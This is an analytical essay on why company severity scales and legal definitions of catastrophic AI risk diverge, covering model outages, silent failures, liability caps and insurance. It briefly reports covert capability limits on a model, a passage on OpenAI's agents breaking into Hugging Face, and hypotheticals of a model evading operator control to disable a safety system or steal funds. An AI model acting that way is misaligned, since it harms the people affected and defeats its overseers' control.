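- Cosmic, which sells content management software, moved its customers' AI agents to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 model automatically. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, says the agents had "zero downtime", though the post is also an advertisement for Cosmic.
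- Staff at Every missed the model and made a list of what to do with it when it returned.
- About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban because it hurt defenders, according to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*.

*The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), from the trade site The State of AI, reports that running sessions failed and that companies that had just built the model into their work got error messages. It also argues that no contract could have kept the model available, because a national security order overrides a service guarantee. That seems right, although a contract could still determine who pays for the loss.

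The episode was a mild test of depending on one supplier. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

In a worse case, the distributor's ordering system would have worked only with Fable 5, and an outage of 18.7 days would have cost the company about $8.5 million. That would have left it with $3.5 million, $1 million less than it needed after the restart, so it would have run out of money about 12 days after the model came back.

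A fallback protects against only some causes of downtime. Cosmic's automatic switch goes to another model from the same developer, so it would have been useless if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. A contract with a second American developer would help if Anthropic failed, but perhaps not if the US government restricted the whole industry. A company can avoid both problems by running an openly available model on its own computers, though this takes more work and the model is usually weaker.

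European companies have particular reason to worry about prolonged downtime. In *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to get'* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously and that there was no ready alternative. Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of British organizations still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. That may be a reasonable choice for a company that can work by hand for three weeks, but it is a poor one for a company with no fallback and a maximum tolerable downtime of 16 days.

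### Systems that keep running while giving wrong answers

AI can also do serious damage without any outage, because a wrong answer may be as prompt and fluent as a right one. Suppose that after an update, the distributor's ordering agent applies an old discount and sells goods at a loss of $300,000 a day. If nobody notices for 20 days, the distributor loses $6 million, half its money, while its records show that the system was available the whole time.

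Maximum tolerable downtime is of little help for a silent failure because it is measured from the moment an activity stops. The company has to plan for the time it takes to notice the error as well as the time it takes to repair it. Regular checks help staff notice errors sooner. If 2% of the orders are wrong, staff who check 50 random orders a day will find one error a day on average, so they would probably catch the discount within a few days.

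Silent failures also undermine the recovery point objective. If a company copies its records hourly, it can restore them to within an hour of a crash. But if the agent has been writing false prices into the records for 20 days and the company deletes its copies after a week, every remaining copy contains false prices.

A model's developer can also cause a silent failure. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed covert limits on the model's capabilities in June 2026, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A customer who doesn't know about such a limit can't tell a restricted answer from the best the model can do. When Fable 5 returned in July, its new safeguards flagged harmless coding requests more often than before, but Anthropic said it would notify users of each blocked request and send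 that request to Opus 4.8. A company can count those notices and decide whether the service is still good enough.

Automatic fallbacks carry a similar danger. After Fable 5 returned, Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 unless the customers switched them back. If the older model made more mistakes at a particular job, a customer could have lost money for weeks even though no outage was recorded. The State of AI advises companies to test a fallback's quality, speed and cost before they need it.

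Partial outages fall between silent failures and complete outages. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that a fault at the model's provider caused errors in Copilot for four and a half hours on July 16, 2026. An average of 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 31%. A company that records its systems only as "up" or "down" might not have recorded the incident. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) reports that another fault at the provider made Fable 5 temporarily unavailable in Copilot two weeks later.

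### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown

The best-documented recent case of prolonged downtime followed a cyberattack in which AI had no reported role. The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its systems worldwide in response. It halted production at its UK factories for five weeks from September 1, 2025, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025). JLR (2025) restarted manufacturing in phases from October 8, but production didn't return to normal until mid-November, so the shutdown lasted either five weeks or almost eleven, depending on which date is counted as its end.

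The financial effects outlasted the shutdown. JLR (2026) reported that its wholesale deliveries from October to December were 43.3% lower than a year earlier, although the planned end of older Jaguar models also reduced them. The company had a net cash outflow of £791 million in the quarter that included September. In the next quarter, when the factories were running most of the time, the outflow was £1.5 billion, according to JLR's February results (JLR, 2026). US tariffs and weak sales in China contributed to that outflow along with the attack. Still, a company with only enough cash to cover the shutdown would have been in trouble after the restart.

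During the shutdown, analysts estimated losses of around £50 million a week, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. Five weeks at that rate comes to £250 million. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that classifies cyberattacks, later estimated the total cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It expected JLR to bear more than half, or over £950 million. The analysts may have counted fewer kinds of loss, but a weekly rate also leaves out losses after the factories reopen.

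The Centre rated the attack Category 3 on a five-point scale, a level that covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) reported the estimate as about $2.5 billion. That is well above California's $1 billion threshold, but much of the loss was missed production, which probably doesn't count as property damage.

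The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) caused losses at more than 5,000 other organizations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Suppliers had no orders from JLR while its factories were shut, and some also had to wait for payment for earlier work. On September 25, more than three weeks into the shutdown, JLR said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it was still working through a backlog of payments to suppliers.

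A small supplier could easily have run out of money first. For example, a parts maker might get 80% of its income from JLR, normally take in and spend £200,000 a week, and have £600,000 in the bank. During the shutdown it would receive only £40,000 a week and lose £160,000, so its money would last less than four weeks. Like the medical practices after the attack on Change Healthcare, it would run out of cash even though its own computers still worked.

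The car industry's trade association held an emergency meeting with parts makers and government officials on September 19, according to SystemTek's *Joint statement on UK government-industry supplier meeting* (2025). JLR set up a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers when it scheduled production rather than later. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, partly to support its suppliers. JLR hadn't drawn any of it by the end of December, so suppliers benefited only indirectly, from greater confidence that JLR could pay. Some suppliers also claimed compensation from JLR for the halted production, according to Autocar Professional's *Cyber-Attack Pushes JLR Into £485m Quarterly Loss*.

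JLR never seems to have come close to running out of money. At the end of September it had £6.6 billion in cash and unused credit, including a £2 billion facility it signed that month. The five-week shutdown was a very expensive setback for JLR, but it could have been catastrophic for a supplier.

### Time limits in financial regulation

Financial regulators already measure the severity of a disruption partly by how long it lasts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to report "major" technology incidents. The detailed rules under DORA set these thresholds:

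| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Time | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical or important function is down for more than 2 hours |
| Clients | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients |
| Transactions | More than 10% of the daily average, by number or value |
| Business partners | More than 30% of the financial counterparties involved in the service |
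| Geography | Effects in at least two EU countries |
| Money | Costs and losses above €100,000 |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints |
| Data | A loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |

An incident is generally major if it affects critical services and meets at least two criteria. Clients, transactions and business partners count together as one criterion. If a bank's payment app fails for three hours and the bank loses €150,000, the incident meets the criteria for downtime and financial loss. A malicious break-in to systems that support a critical service can count as major by itself if it might lead to a loss of data.

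The bank must send its first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. DORA's monetary threshold is thousands of times lower than California's, but "major" marks incidents that supervisors need to hear about, and many of these are nowhere near catastrophic. The two-hour limit avoids a difficulty in the AI Act, which counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "irreversible".

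DORA's rules deal fairly well with the problems that AI adds. Downtime starts when a service becomes fully or partly unavailable, so the four and a half hours of errors in Copilot could have exceeded the two-hour limit at a bank that used the model for a critical function. The incident would still have needed to meet another criterion to count as major. Banks must also combine incidents that have the same apparent cause, occur at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria. California's definition, which requires a "single incident", has no such rule.

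Wrong outputs can also count, but only if someone at the company notices them. If a bank's AI system writes false balances into customers' accounts for 20 days, the service has no downtime, but the incident has lasted more than 24 hours and the data have lost their integrity.

British regulators let financial firms set their own limits on downtime. Banks, insurers and some other financial firms must identify their important business services, such as making payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each. This is the most disruption, measured in time and any other useful units, that the service can suffer before any more could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the financial system. For banks and insurers, regulators also consider the firm's own safety and soundness. Since March 31, 2025, regulators have required firms to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible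 scenarios.

One bank might set its impact tolerance for payments at 24 hours and another at 48, as long as each can justify its choice to the regulators. Harm is intolerable if the firm can't easily put it right, so one customer losing a house purchase counts for more than thousands having to log in again later. A bank could probably survive a week without its payment app, but many of its customers couldn't go a week without paying for food or rent. Its impact tolerance may therefore have to be much shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime it would set if it considered only its own survival.

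The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has set a common limit for the payment system, under which disrupted payments should go through by the end of the day they are due. But the committee accepts that if data may be corrupt, restarting in time to meet the limit could do more harm than missing it. The distributor would face the same choice after its agent wrote false prices into the records for 20 days. It could reopen at once and risk selling more goods at a loss, or stay closed while staff checked the records, which would cost $0.5 million a day from the fourth day.

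## Why the public and the company definitions diverge

British regulators make banks consider harm to their customers as well as to themselves when the banks set limits on downtime. Most companies face no such rule, and their managers rate an event mostly by what it would do to the company. Those ratings differ from the legal definitions of catastrophic risk mainly because a company can lose only what it owns but can do far more harm than that to other people.

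### The argument from capped loss

The argument has four premises:

1. A company's severity scale measures loss to the company.
2. A company can't lose more than it owns.
3. The harm it can do to other people has no such limit.
4. A law on catastrophic risk measures harm to the public.

The first two premises imply that the company's scale has a maximum, because a loss large enough to put the company out of business scores as high as any larger loss. A public scale keeps rising past that point because larger events do more harm to their victims, whether or not anyone can compensate them. The two scales must therefore rate some events differently.

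The distributor has $9 million in cash and a $30 million warehouse, and it owes $20 million, so its owners' stake is about $19 million. Suppose an AI system that controls the warehouse's refrigeration causes an ammonia leak, and the neighbors suffer $19 million of damage. Paying their claims would wipe out the owners' stake. A leak that did $190 million of damage would do the same, so the two leaks are equally bad for the owners, although the second does ten times as much harm.

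The ceiling also explains why so many company-level catastrophes do not meet the legal definition. The owners' $19 million is less than 2% of California's $1 billion threshold for property damage, so the distributor can lose everything without coming near it.

Shareholders' losses are also capped, because limited liability means they risk only the money they invested. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, point out that even general partners, who supposedly have unlimited liability, can use bankruptcy to avoid paying more than the assets they have at the time. Abolishing limited liability would therefore raise the cap on shareholders' losses but not remove it.

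The first premise is a simplification, since many company scales also count harm to people. The University of Massachusetts gives its top rating to an event that kills one person. But that scale has a ceiling too, so an event that kills 1,000 people gets the same rating.

### How the ceiling changes a company's decisions

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how limited assets affect a company's choices. A person or company is "judgment proof" if they can't pay the full amount a court orders. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

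In the model, a company chooses how much care to take. Care costs x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm L, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes:

x + p(x) × L

A company with assets y, smaller than L, will pay at most y. If it has to pay for any accident it causes, and cares only about its average outcome, it minimizes:

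x + p(x) × y

Since y is smaller than L, the company generally takes less care than it should.

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets. Its model has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that does $50 billion of harm, and a safeguard that costs $10 million a year would halve that chance.

Benefit to the public: 1/2,000 × $50 billion = $25 million per year

Benefit to the developer: 1/2,000 × $2 billion = $1 million per year

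The safeguard is worth far more to the public than it costs, but the developer would lose money on it unless it had at least $20 billion at stake.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the safeguard counts as reasonable care, installing it removes all of the developer's liability instead of half. It then saves the developer $2 million a year, but it would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $10 billion at stake, five times what it owns.

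The ceiling also affects whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose releasing it without the safeguard would bring $30 million a year in benefits, all of which the developer collects as profit. The expected harm is $50 million a year, so the release does more harm than good. But the developer's own expected loss is only $2 million, so it releases the model anyway. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

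Insurance could correct both decisions if the premium reflected all the expected harm, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful a company is. Otherwise, the insured company may take even less care than before.

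Anthropic warned prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies that deploy AI are also losing coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

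A legislature could also require a minimum level of assets, which Shavell (2005) examined. This requirement shuts out companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Direct regulation of safety avoids that problem, but it is only as good as the regulator's rules, and a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

The state AI laws are a mild form of direct regulation, because they require disclosure and leave the choice of safeguards to developers. Shavell's model gives a good reason for defining catastrophic risk by harm to the public. If a legislature defined the risk by the developer's own loss, the developer could ignore the harm it already has too little reason to prevent.

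### Where the ceiling is for the largest developers

The developer with $2 billion is small by current standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing in November 2026. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million per death, the deaths in an attack that killed 51 people would be valued at about $673 million, or about 0.5% of that amount.

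A company like Anthropic could pay for all the harm from such an attack and stay in business, so the ceiling can't explain why it might rate the attack as less than catastrophic for itself. A simpler explanation is that the sum is small for a company of that size, and the company might not have to pay it anyway, since none of the state laws gives victims a right to compensation.

The ceiling starts to matter in much larger disasters:

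$131 billion ÷ $13.2 million per death ≈ 9,900 deaths

Courts don't award damages by this formula, so the result is only a rough guide. The true ceiling might be lower, because Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and victims might have to compete with computing suppliers for its money. Or it might be higher, because a listed company can raise money by selling new shares, though few investors would want them after a disaster.

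The argument from capped loss applies best to small companies, which an ordinary accident can bankrupt, and to disasters with thousands of deaths, which are the ones OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. It applies less well to an attack with 60 casualties that involves a rich developer's model.

### What $1 billion means to different companies

The legal threshold for property damage is the same for every company, but its importance to the company varies enormously. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The quarter had 92 days, so OpenAI took in about $109 million a day:

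$1 billion ÷ $109 million per day ≈ 9.2 days

However, Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the same period. The company would therefore have to take the $1 billion from its investors' money.

For Anthropic, $1 billion is an even smaller share of the company's value. It is about 0.08% of the $1.3 trillion reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) and about 0.07% of the $1.5 trillion reported in *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Scripps News, 2026).

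| Company | Compared with | $1 billion is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | 9.2 days of revenue |
| Anthropic | market value of $1.3 trillion on its first trading day | 0.08% |
| Anthropic | $131 billion on hand before the listing | 0.8% |
| The distributor | spending of $6 million a month | almost 14 years of spending |

A fixed sum is still the right choice for a law. If a model destroys a family's house, the family's loss doesn't depend on the size of the company that built the model. A threshold of 1% of the developer's value would let Anthropic ignore damage below $13 billion, while a small rival would have to plan for damage of a few million. But a fixed sum borrowed from the law would be useless for a company's own scale, because the distributor would never reach the top level and OpenAI would reach it with a loss it could make up in less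 than two weeks.

### Duties and budgets

A legal threshold determines whether a duty applies, so its exact value matters. If California raised its casualty threshold from 50 to 100, a developer could leave an attack with 80 casualties out of its published framework.

Companies mainly use their scales to decide where to spend money first. Suppose a retailer has $3 million for new safeguards and rates an outage at 20 points, a data leak at 12 and a biased hiring tool at 6. Doubling every score wouldn't change the order of spending. Managers can also change the scale next year if the ranking looks wrong, so they have little reason to argue about whether "catastrophic" should start at $5 million or $6 million. Lawyers would take that argument very seriously if the threshold were in a statute.

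The two kinds of definition also rely on different evidence. A retailer can estimate the cost of an outage from its own records and from what happened to other companies. Even these estimates took time to develop. Semafor reports that insurers had no loss history for cyberattacks in the 2010s and suffered heavy losses, then raised premiums, narrowed coverage and built better models.

Companies can learn about outages from experience, but a mass-casualty AI disaster would kill too many people for anyone to learn about it that way. A manager who has to put a number on every risk will therefore have a fairly good estimate for an outage but little more than a guess for a nerve agent attack, and may be tempted to leave the guess out. A legislature can require developers to consider the attack if it is "foreseeable and material", without giving a probability.

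Surveys of risk managers reflect this interest in familiar losses. For its Risk Barometer 2026, the insurer Allianz asked more than 3,300 risk specialists to name up to three of the most important business risks. Cyber incidents came first, chosen by 42% of respondents. AI rose from tenth place to second, with 32%, and business interruption was third, with 29%. A 2025 survey of almost 3,000 business leaders and risk managers by the insurance broker Aon also put cyberattacks first, followed by business interruption.

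Allianz says managers' concern about AI is over operations, legal liability and reputation. These are all losses to the company, so AI's high ranking doesn't mean that managers have started to worry about mass casualties. In the survey discussed earlier, 272 experts assessed harm to society instead, and they gave the highest probability of catastrophe to AI with dangerous capabilities.

The business surveys are also a poor measure of severity. A manager may choose cyberattacks because they happen constantly, even if no single attack would close the company.

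### Four combinations

An event can be catastrophic for a company, meet the state laws' definition, do both or do neither:

| | Meets the state laws' definition | Doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic for the company** | A frontier model that runs a chemical plant evades its operators' control, disables a safety system and kills 60 people. *Law:* more than 50 deaths, and evading control is on the list of conduct. *Company:* the plant's owner faces claims for more than it owns. | The distributor's AI ordering system fails for a month. *Law:* nobody is hurt, and no property loss comes near $1 billion. *Company:* it runs out of money and misses payroll. |
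| **Not catastrophic for the company** | An attacker gets expert-level help from a frontier model, makes a nerve agent and seriously injures 60 people. *Law:* more than 50 serious injuries, and help with a chemical weapon is on the list. *Company:* a developer with $100 billion can pay any likely damages. | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. *Law:* the conduct fits, but nobody is hurt and the damage is small. *Company:* OpenAI continues to operate and grow. |

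The column depends only on the event, but the row also depends on the company. If the model in the nerve agent attack came from a developer with $50 million in the bank, the damages could bankrupt the developer, which would move the attack to the top row. The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown belongs at the bottom right for the carmaker, but at the top right for any small supplier that ran out of cash while waiting for orders.

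KNP, the British haulage group, belongs at the top right because it collapsed after a ransomware attack in which no frontier model was reported to have played a role. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed after a bank run, belongs there too.

Sometimes the company's loss is also the public harm. If an unsupervised frontier model stole $1.2 billion from a bank with $1 billion in capital, the theft would meet the legal definition and leave the bank insolvent. The theft would belong at the top left, even though people outside the bank might lose nothing if deposit insurance covered its customers.

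A lawsuit can also be a catastrophe for a company without meeting the legal definition. Authors sued Anthropic over its alleged use of pirated books to train its models. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes the company's lawyers, who warned of "potentially business-threatening" damages. The laws' list of conduct doesn't include copying books, so even a ruinous verdict would have fallen outside their definition. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which is more than the legal threshold for property damage, but the settlement wasn't a catastrophe under either definition because the law doesn't cover the conduct and the company survived.

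### Lawsuits and reputation

One objection to the argument from capped loss is that harm to the public eventually becomes a loss to the company, because victims sue, customers leave and governments impose new rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that a severe incident could bring it liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. On this view, a company that manages its own risks well should also protect the public.

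Each developer has some reason to care about its rivals' safety. Anthropic has warned that a serious incident at another developer could damage the whole industry and lead to sweeping regulation.

But what the company pays may not be in proportion to the harm. Victims of an attack may not know which model the attacker used, and if they do, they have to persuade a court that the developer, and not only the attacker, should pay. In the earlier example, if victims had a 20% chance of winning, the safeguard worth $25 million to the public would be worth only $0.2 million to the developer, down from $1 million. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doubts that liability gives frontier developers enough reason to take care. It suggests that insurers can sometimes do better, just as a fire insurer with customers throughout a neighborhood gains when any one house becomes safer.

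Reputation is an even less reliable guide. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's revenue from July to September was almost 50% higher than in the previous quarter. This suggests that a widely reported loss of control need not hurt a company's sales soon afterwards. It doesn't prove that customers are indifferent, because the attack did little damage and revenue might have grown faster without it.

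The damage to a company's reputation can also be out of proportion to the harm it caused. If newspapers linked a small company's chatbot to one death, the company might lose all its customers within a month, even if the chatbot turned out to have played no part. That would be a catastrophe for the company, but the harm to the public would be far below California's threshold.

Lawsuits and bad publicity can't cost a company more than it has. They bring the company's loss closer to the public's for small and medium-sized harms, but not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

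### Anthropic's two accounts of the same risks

Another objection is that frontier developers already write about harm to the public. Their safety frameworks don't mention payroll, and Anthropic's defines catastrophic risk partly by threats to human existence. If developers think of catastrophe as harm to the public, the first premise looks false for them.

Anthropic's stock market listing makes it possible to check this, because the company had to describe its risks again for investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

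Much of what the filing describes could come from a safety framework. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy. The filing also warns that AI could progress faster than Anthropic can evaluate and safeguard new models.

Anthropic's investor filing and its Responsible Scaling Policy both cover the risk that safety measures can't keep up with the models, but they focus on different consequences. According to the filing, quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the result would be more safety incidents, regulation and harm to the company's reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". The policy focuses on what the models might do to the world.

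The filing also lists these dangers alongside ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, failing to get enough computing power, losing one of a few large customers, and Anthropic's long-running dispute with the Pentagon. Any of these could reduce the value of the shares, though none belongs in a safety framework.

The filing lists safety work itself as a risk to the company. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model if it needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and its relations with customers. Such a delay would reduce risk to the public while adding to the company's own risk.

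Commentators disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan suggests that its risk disclosures may be the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz thinks it greatly understates the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. Both may be right, since Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compares the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere. The length of the section is weak evidence for either view. American companies have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because a shareholder who loses money may sue over one they left out.

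In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing counts harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He checks it for gaps against a register of 103 AI risks that he maintains. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills among people who let AI do their work. His examples of harm include a Polish doctor whose skills eroded and a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harms to everyone else.

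The objection is fair in that a safety framework already does part of this, at least for the gravest risks. But Chakravorti's examples would not fit in one, because they are slow, individual harms far below any threshold for catastrophe. A listing document isn't an obvious place for them either, since its purpose is to tell investors how they might lose money.

Anthropic's legal form further complicates the first premise. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the victims of a nerve agent attack couldn't bring a claim that the board had breached it by neglecting them in favor of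 profits.

Within each frontier developer, then, the safety team uses one scale and the finance department uses another, and the public usually can't see which prevails when they conflict. A deploying company typically has only the finance department's scale. The distributor, for example, publishes no safety framework and isn't asked for one.

### How much lobbying explains

A more cynical explanation is that the legal threshold is high because companies wanted it high. California's legislators did narrow SB 53 in response to its opponents, and the list of conduct leaves out most accidents, which suits developers.

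Lobbying explains only part of the text. Legislators also halved the casualty threshold while making those concessions. If companies had controlled the definition, the threshold would have stayed the same or risen.

Lobbying can explain where the legal threshold is, but not why companies call a missed payroll a catastrophe. The University of Massachusetts, for example, set its top financial rating at 5% of revenue without being lobbied. If California adopted AB 1, the threshold of one death or serious injury would narrow the gap between the legal and company definitions, but the distributor's month offline would still fall outside the legal one as long as nobody was hurt.

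Capped loss also helps explain the lobbying. The developer with $2 billion gains only $1 million a year from a safeguard that costs $10 million. If a legislature tried to make the safeguard compulsory, defeating the bill would save the developer $9 million a year. Without the safeguard, the expected harm to the public would be $25 million a year higher, but that harm is spread over millions of people who have probably never heard of the bill.

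## Ways of putting public harm and company loss on one scale

The developer with $2 billion ignores most of the harm it could do because only its own losses appear in its accounts. Three methods could make it consider the rest. A company can score public harm alongside its own losses, an insurer can charge for that harm in advance, or a legislature can make the company liable and require proof that it can pay.

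### A second column on the company's scale

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. It recommends documenting possible effects on "individuals, communities, organizations, society, and the planet", and the likelihood and magnitude of each. It has little detail on catastrophes. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) was meant to supply more.

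Barrett and colleagues took most of their severity scale from an older NIST guide. The scale works much like the federal standard FIPS 199, but it counts harm to other organizations and to society as a whole, and it has a "very high" rating for events with several severe or catastrophic effects. Barrett and colleagues added warning signs of catastrophe for society, such as one failure that could hit many essential services at once, or the same bias reaching a large part of the population. They tell organizations not to ignore a scenario just because nobody can measure its size or probability yet.

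This scale counts harm to society, but it gives one rating for everything, so a manager who sees only the rating can't tell who would be hurt. Two columns keep the losses apart, as in this illustrative table:

| Level | Loss to the company | Harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1% of its risk capacity | no injuries, and less than $100,000 of damage |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | minor injuries, or $100,000 to $10 million of damage |
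| 3 | more than 10%, up to all of it | 1 to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $10 million to $1 billion of damage |
| 4 | more than its risk capacity | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |

The company's column uses shares of its risk capacity, so a small distributor and a large developer can both use it. The other column has fixed amounts, and its top level borrows California's figures. Here are three events scored with the table:

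| Event | Company | Everyone else | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI ordering system fails for a month. The distributor runs through its $12 million and misses payroll, and its customers lose $500,000. | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AI-controlled infusion pumps kill three patients. The hospital group, with a risk capacity of $400 million, pays $15 million. | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| An attacker makes a nerve agent with a frontier model's help and seriously injures 60 people. The developer, with a risk capacity of $100 billion, pays $600 million. | 1 | 4 | 4 |

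Each event should be rated by the higher of its two column scores. If managers averaged the columns instead, the ordering failure would score 3 and the other two events 2.5 each. The ordering failure, which makes groceries late, would then rank above a nerve agent attack, and the attack would rank level with the event that causes three deaths.

The levels can be used only to decide who must approve a risk, with level 4 always going to the board. Putting a missed payroll and 51 casualties at the same level then means that the board should know about both, not that they are equally bad. The board should see both the public and company scores, because otherwise threats to the company could distract it from threats to the public within level 4. A risk at level 4 in the public column should reach the board however unlikely it is, since an ordinary risk matrix would rank it lower for being unlikely.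 A developer whose model could kill thousands needs further levels in the public column, with no equivalents in the company column.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend that developers use risk matrices to compare and prioritize risks. They add that companies need procedures to make sure the results affect decisions. The method's main weakness is that the results may not affect decisions, because a score doesn't change who pays. The developer with $2 billion could rate its possible disaster at level 4 and still lose money by buying the $10 million safeguard. However, Barrett and colleagues suggest that courts and insurers may come to expect companies to follow NIST's guidance as part of taking due care, which would give the score some legal weight.

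Companies that deploy AI models also lack the information to fill in the second column. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same hiring model and each unfairly rejects 20 applicants a year. Each employer would see a small problem, if it noticed one at all, and only the model's developer could count all 20,000 people.

### What a premium does

Insurance can turn possible harm to the public into a bill that the company has to pay every year. The developer's model has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $50 billion of harm. If an insurer covered all of it, the premium, leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, would be:

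1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million per year

The safeguard halves the risk, so it would save the developer $25 million a year in premiums. At a cost of $10 million, it is now worth buying.

This works only if the insurer can estimate the probability, check that the safeguard is in place, and pay $50 billion. The developer must also be legally liable for the harm, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. Finally, the cover must be large, because with a limit of $300 million the same calculation gives a premium of $300,000. The safeguard then saves only $150,000 a year, and the developer has no reason to install it.

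That limit is realistic. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that the figure was disputed. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million per death, $300 million corresponds to about 23 deaths, fewer than half the number in California's definition. An executive at Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged the cover, said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for AI model providers.

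According to *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (Econofact, 2026), some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. This can make a claim easier to pay, but it doesn't raise the maximum the company could pay. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

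### Exclusions and silent cover

Companies that deploy AI have a different problem, because their existing insurance may stop covering it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff's lawyer alleged AI use.

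Insurers don't always apply the exclusions they file. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. For now, businesses can get cover for injuries and physical damage that faulty AI causes.

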